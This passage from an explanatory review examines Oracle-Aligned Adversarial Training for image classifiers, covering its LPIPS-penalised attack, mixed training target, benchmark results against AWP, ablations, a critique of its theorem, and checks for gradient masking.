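$$\mathrm{CE}(f(\hat x),y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\hat x).$$

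The first term rewards the attack for fooling the network, and the second penalises it for changing the features. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Here is an invented example with three versions of a frog photograph:

| Version | Classification loss | LPIPS distance | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Random-looking speckle | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
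| Faint antlers | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −5.0 |

Without the penalty, the attack adds the antlers. At λ = 1 it adds the speckle instead, which is less damaging but leaves the picture looking like a frog. At λ = 5 the penalty outweighs any gain, so the attack leaves the photograph unchanged. The aim is therefore to find the smallest λ that keeps the antlers out of most images.

Addepalli and colleagues chose a maximum λ of 1 after looking at examples. On the five CIFAR-10 images they show under this attack at 16/255, a ResNet-18 trained with OA-AT misclassified four at λ = 0, three at λ = 1 and none at λ = 2. The perturbations were smooth at λ = 0 but not at the higher values, and the images at λ = 1 looked to the researchers like the originals. During training, λ rises from 0 to 1 as the bound rises from 12/255 to 16/255.

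LPIPS needs a network to supply the features. Addepalli and colleagues found that the standard AlexNet did not separate the two kinds of perturbation, so they use a network whose weights are a running average of those of the network they are training. The averaged network is robust by the last quarter of training and doesn't need to be trained separately. OA-AT took 7 hours and 16 minutes on one GPU, compared with 7 hours and 27 minutes for AWP.

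### The mixed target

The other half of the steps in the last quarter works as follows:

1. PGD attacks the photograph at a reference bound, which is 24/255 for the ResNet-18, and finds a perturbation $\hat\delta$.
2. The method limits $\hat\delta$ to the current bound, which gives a smaller perturbation $\tilde\delta$. At a current bound of 14/255, for example, a change of +20 becomes +14, while a change of −9 stays the same.
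3. The network makes one prediction for the clean photograph and another for the image with the full perturbation $\hat\delta$.
4. Training moves the prediction for the image with the smaller perturbation towards a mixture of these two.

In symbols, the adversarial part of the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\tilde\delta)\,\big\|\,\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(x+\hat\delta)\big).$$

Suppose the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 and "deer" 0.1 on the clean photograph, but 0.2 and 0.8 on the strongly perturbed one. With α = 0.8, the target for "frog" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 and the target for "deer" is 0.24, whereas ordinary training would use 0.9 and 0.1.

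This is a modest change. With α = 0.8 and a clean prediction of 0.9 for "frog", the target for "frog" is at least 0.72 even if the network is certain that the perturbed image shows a deer. The network therefore learns to classify the perturbed image as a frog with less confidence. This falls short of Addepalli and colleagues' ideal, in which the prediction would match the oracle label.

The reference bound is larger than the current one because a stronger perturbation should look more clearly like its new class. But limiting the perturbation to the current bound afterwards makes the attack weaker than one designed for that bound. In tests, a larger reference bound raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy overall, although robust accuracy was best at an intermediate value.

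Addepalli and colleagues give contradictory accounts of how α changes during training. In the main text they write that they increase α and λ, but in the supplement they write that α falls from 1 to 0.8 as the bound rises from 12/255 to 16/255. The 2021 workshop paper and its supplement contain the same contradiction.

A falling α makes more sense. At α = 1 the target is the clean prediction, as in the earlier epochs, so starting there changes training gradually. A larger perturbation is also more likely to change the label, which is a reason to give the clean prediction less weight. If α falls, it averages 0.9 over the last quarter, so on average only about a tenth of the target comes from the perturbed image.

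The public code doesn't resolve the contradiction, because Addepalli and colleagues' instructions for it contain only a single value for the mixing weight. But the instructions list very different settings for the larger WideResNet-34-10, with a mixing weight of 0.45 and a reference bound of 16/255. The trained network's file name also contains 0.45. If this number is α, the target in the example becomes 0.515 for "frog" and 0.485 for "deer", and a slightly more confident "deer" prediction would make "deer" the favoured answer. The mixed target may therefore matter much more for the WideResNet than the ResNet-18 settings suggest.

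### Results on four datasets

The next table compares the accuracy of AWP (before each arrow) with that of OA-AT (after it). The small bound is 8/255 and the large one is 16/255, except on SVHN, where they are 4/255 and 12/255. For CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the AWP figures come from versions that Addepalli and colleagues improved with some of the additional techniques used in OA-AT.

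| Dataset and network | Clean | AutoAttack, small bound | Square and RayS, large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.47% → 80.24% | 49.87% → 50.88% | 27.20% → 29.56% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 83.89% → 84.07% | 52.44% → 53.22% | 27.69% → 30.76% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.36% → 85.32% | 56.17% → 58.04% | 30.87% → 35.31% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.88% → 61.70% | 25.52% → 26.77% | 11.85% → 13.87% |
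| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 62.73% → 65.73% | 29.59% → 30.35% | 14.96% → 17.15% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 91.91% → 94.61% | 75.72% → 77.96% | 35.49% → 39.24% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 82.73% → 82.98% | 57.40% → 59.31% | 42.52% → 48.01% |

OA-AT is more robust in every row, and its clean accuracy is about the same or higher. The gains are largest at the large bound. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, OA-AT classifies 444 more of the 10,000 test images correctly under Square and RayS, and 187 more under AutoAttack at 8/255.

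The PGD-AT ResNet-18 trained at 16/255 is more robust than OA-AT at that bound, by one point under Square and four points under GAMA-PGD, but its clean accuracy is 15 points lower. Addepalli and colleagues chose the baselines for their main CIFAR-10 comparison to have a clean accuracy of around 80%, so their claim is about the best robustness at that clean accuracy.

The fairest evidence that OA-AT improves the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness comes from comparing networks with similar robustness. AWP followed by extended training at 16/255 is almost as accurate as OA-AT under GAMA-PGD at that bound, but OA-AT is five points more accurate on clean images and 2.4 points more accurate under Square.

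OA-AT's WideResNet also did better than AWP against attacks that neither method used in training. Under AutoAttack with an L2 bound of 1, its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 34.54%, against 28.86% for AWP. With an L1 bound of 5, which limits the sum of all the changes, the figures were 45.72% and 37.29%. On images with common kinds of corruption, OA-AT's advantage was only one point. When Addepalli and colleagues trained both methods on L2 attacks instead of L-inf ones, OA-AT was about two points better on CIFAR-10 under Square at a bound of 1, and equally good under AutoAttack at the usual bound of 0.5.

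### How much the extra techniques help

OA-AT also uses some general training techniques, so part of its advantage might not come from how it handles large bounds. One is AutoAugment, which alters training images with automatically chosen edits, and OA-AT applies it to every image when training the CIFAR-10 WideResNet. The AWP network in the table was trained without AutoAugment, but adding it lowered AWP's accuracy under GAMA-PGD at 8/255 from 56.34% to 52.62%. The comparison is therefore fair to AWP, although it doesn't show how much AutoAugment helped OA-AT on the WideResNet.

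Averaging the weights during training makes little difference. The OA-AT WideResNet scores 36.93% under Square at 16/255 with averaging and 36.75% without it. On CIFAR-100, two other techniques together raise the clean accuracy of OA-AT with a ResNet-18 by 1.4 points. These are label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain, and warmup, which increases the learning rate gradually at the start of training. This gain accounts for most of OA-AT's 1.8-point lead over AWP, but the same two techniques did not raise AWP's clean accuracy when AutoAugment was already in use.

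OA-AT's advantage at 8/255 on the WideResNet is less settled. In their workshop paper, Addepalli and colleagues reported 55.67% for OA-AT and 55.69% for AWP under AutoAttack at 8/255, though OA-AT was 2.5 points better under Square at 16/255. A year later, OA-AT led by 1.9 points under AutoAttack at 8/255. The later networks trained for 200 epochs instead of 110, and the OA-AT settings, including the reference bound, had also changed. Without runs that change one setting at a time, nobody can tell which of these changes produced the gain.

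OA-AT does not seem to need careful tuning for each dataset. On SVHN, the settings from the CIFAR-10 WideResNet gave 95.17% clean accuracy and 39.12% under the Square attack, compared with 94.61% and 39.56% after tuning. On CIFAR-100, the untuned network was one point lower than the tuned one in clean accuracy and half a point lower under Square.

### Which parts produce the gain

Addepalli and colleagues removed parts of OA-AT one at a time and retrained the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last row is AWP trained at 8/255. The attack columns use GAMA-PGD and Square.

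| Training | Clean | GAMA-PGD, 8/255 | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound, neither oracle component | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |
| Rising bound, neither oracle component | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Rising bound and mixed target | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% | 31.37% |
| Rising bound and LPIPS penalty | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% | 31.23% |
| Full OA-AT | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |
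| AWP at 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 19.66% | 28.51% |

Full OA-AT has 8.6 points more clean accuracy than the version with a fixed bound. The rising bound accounts for 5.5 of these points, and the two oracle components account for the other 3.1. The split is similar on CIFAR-100, where the rising bound accounts for 6.8 of 9.3 points.

OA-AT is more robust than AWP at 16/255 even without its oracle components. That version beats AWP by 5.3 points under GAMA-PGD at this bound but has 3.3 points less clean accuracy. Adding both components recovers most of the clean accuracy but lowers GAMA-PGD accuracy at 16/255 by 2.2 points. It also raises accuracy at 8/255 by 0.9 points.

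The drop in accuracy under GAMA-PGD could be harmless if this attack changes some of the true labels. But accuracy under Square also falls, by 0.85 points, and Addepalli and colleagues assume that Square preserves the true label. If they are right, the oracle components make the ResNet-18 slightly worse on images that it should classify correctly. The drop under Square is about six times the standard deviation of 0.14 that they measured over three runs of the full method. On the WideResNet, adding the LPIPS penalty raised accuracy under Square by 0.25 points and clean accuracy by 1.85, so the drop may disappear in a larger network.

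The ResNet-18 pattern would also fit a simpler explanation, that both components make training easier. An attack with an LPIPS penalty is less damaging than one without, and the mixed target reduces the loss for changing an answer. In the frog example, suppose the network gives the image it is training on the same 0.2 for "frog" and 0.8 for "deer". The KL term is then 1.36 with the clean prediction as the target and 0.70 with the mixture at α = 0.8. Since β doubles from 1.5 to 3 over the same epochs, the mixture roughly cancels the increase for this image.

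Either change should raise clean accuracy and lower robustness at 16/255, whether or not any labels have changed. In sensitivity tests by Addepalli and colleagues, a smaller α or a larger λ had this effect, and they explain the α result by the weaker attack. But with λ near zero, clean and robust accuracy both fell, which they attribute to oracle-sensitive images. The ablation matches this fall in robustness only at 8/255. At 16/255, removing the LPIPS penalty raised accuracy slightly.

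The ablation doesn't include a control that keeps the rising bound, drops the oracle components, and uses a slightly lower maximum bound or a smaller β to reach the same 80% clean accuracy. If that control matched OA-AT's robustness, the oracle components would be just another way to weaken training. The 0.9-point gain at 8/255 is some evidence against this, but a lower maximum bound might also improve accuracy at 8/255.

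The choice of LPIPS doesn't seem to matter much. Addepalli and colleagues replaced it with the discriminator from their attack tests and got 80.56% clean accuracy and 31.17% accuracy under the Square attack. These results are almost the same as with LPIPS, although accuracy at 8/255 fell by 0.65 points. Any penalty that stops a perturbation from following the shapes in the picture may work about as well, even if it doesn't match human judgements of similarity.

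### The network as a substitute for a person

The mixed target uses the network's prediction to estimate what a person would see, but the attack produces images that the network is likely to misclassify. If the network classifies an altered image of a frog as a deer, the attack may have added antlers, or it may have added harmless speckle that the network wrongly associates with deer. In the second case, a person still sees a frog, but the mixed target moves the network towards "deer", so training does less to correct the mistake it is supposed to remove.

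In the labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network for only about one in nine of the attacked images it misclassified at 8/255, and 72% of those images kept a valid original label. If the mixed target had used that network's predictions on those images, it would usually have trained the model towards a wrong label. Agreement is probably better at OA-AT's reference bounds of 16/255 and 24/255, because larger perturbations can change the object more, but nobody has measured by how much.

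The trained ResNet-18 misclassifies 77% of test images under GAMA-PGD at 16/255, and an equally good attack at 24/255 would fool it at least as often. A mixed target would therefore contain a wrong class for most test images. Training images may be harder to attack, since the network has learned from them. Mixing also limits the harm, because at α = 0.8 four-fifths of the target still comes from the clean image.

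Addepalli and colleagues don't report asking people to label any of these images. A direct test would show people the strongly perturbed photographs from the last quarter of training and compare their answers with the network's. It could also check the proportions in the target. If the target for the less perturbed image is 0.76 "frog" and 0.24 "deer", about a quarter of people should call that image a deer. The same people could label images from the LPIPS attack to check whether λ = 1 preserves the object.

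### A theorem that holds for an attack that does nothing

Addepalli and colleagues also state a theorem that, when the LPIPS attack is run on a robust network, the best perturbation produces an oracle-invariant image for some λ above zero. Their proof lets λ grow without limit. They argue that a perturbation that changed the oracle's label would also change the robust network's features, so its LPIPS distance would be above zero. A large enough λ would then give it a very low score, so it could not be the best perturbation.

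In the invented example, the best perturbation at λ = 5 is the unchanged photograph, which is oracle-invariant but no longer an attack. The theorem gives no value of λ that preserves the label while fooling the network, so it does not support choosing λ = 1. That choice rests on the example pictures and the training results.

The proof also assumes that a change of label always changes the robust network's features. Tramèr and colleagues found networks on MNIST that kept the same prediction after an image was changed so that people saw a different digit. If a network's features also barely change, the LPIPS distance will be small and the penalty won't prevent that change to the image. OA-AT measures the distance with an averaged copy of the network it is training, so if that network becomes too insensitive to real changes in the object, the penalty does too.

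### When the alternating steps should begin

OA-AT starts treating the two kinds of image differently at three-quarters of the maximum bound. This threshold is 12/255 for CIFAR-10, although Addepalli and colleagues elsewhere give 8/255 as the imperceptible radius. For SVHN, where the maximum is 12/255, the threshold is 9/255, more than twice the 4/255 up to which they consider perturbations imperceptible. OA-AT therefore uses ordinary training on some perturbations that are visible by the researchers' own standard.

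Visible perturbations don't always change the label, so this doesn't prove that the alternating steps start too late. But the deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found at 8/255 suggest that a few labels change even before 12/255. The starting point was evidently not critical for good results on SVHN, where OA-AT beat AWP by more than two points in all three columns of the results table. Varying the starting point would show whether an earlier start helps.

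### Checks for gradient masking

OA-AT trains against weakened attacks part of the time, so a better attack might show that it is less robust than it appears. Addepalli and colleagues checked for this in several ways. As the bound grew, accuracy under seven-step PGD fell steadily to zero on 1,000 test images, and the loss under a one-step attack rose in a straight line. The straight line suggests that the gradients reliably describe the loss around each image. A one-step black-box attack also did much less damage than attacks using the network's own gradients.

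They also attacked the ResNet-18 at 8/255 with seven strong methods, including some that target particular wrong classes, one that restarts 100 times from different positions, and one that rescales the network's outputs. Accuracy was between 50.88% and 51.47% under all seven. On the WideResNet, supplementing AutoAttack with an attack that targets each wrong class lowered accuracy from 58.04% to 58.03%, a difference of one image.

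These tests are more convincing than the checklist that the masked MNIST network of Shaeiri and colleagues passed, because seven different attacks reached nearly the same result. However, most of the tests were at 8/255, and masking is a greater danger at larger bounds. There is less evidence at 16/255, but it is still reassuring. AutoAttack lowers the ResNet-18's accuracy to 22.05%, close to GAMA-PGD's 22.73%, and both attacks lower it more than Square does, as they do on the standard defences.

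Addepalli and colleagues, who designed OA-AT, ran all of these tests and the comparisons with AWP. They have published the code and trained networks, so other researchers can attack the same networks or rerun the training with the missing controls.

### Objections to the larger bound itself

OA-AT would be of limited use if perturbations of 16/255 were not a serious threat. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* reports human trials in which people usually missed weak perturbations but were much better at detecting strong ones. It argues that attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as successful, and that weaker attacks are more dangerous because a human operator would not spot them.

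That is a good reason to prioritise small bounds when someone checks the images. It is a weaker reason when software makes the decision alone, or when the people who see the image want the attack to succeed, as viewers of a pirated boxing match would. Even an operator who notices an altered picture may do so only after the classifier has acted on it.

Another response to label conflict is to lower the bound where perturbations seem likely to change the true label. *SORA* lowers its usual bound to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images, partly to avoid accidentally changing their true labels. This is much simpler than OA-AT and needs no substitute for human judgement during training. But, like a smaller bound for a single image, it gives up robustness to larger changes that preserve the true label.
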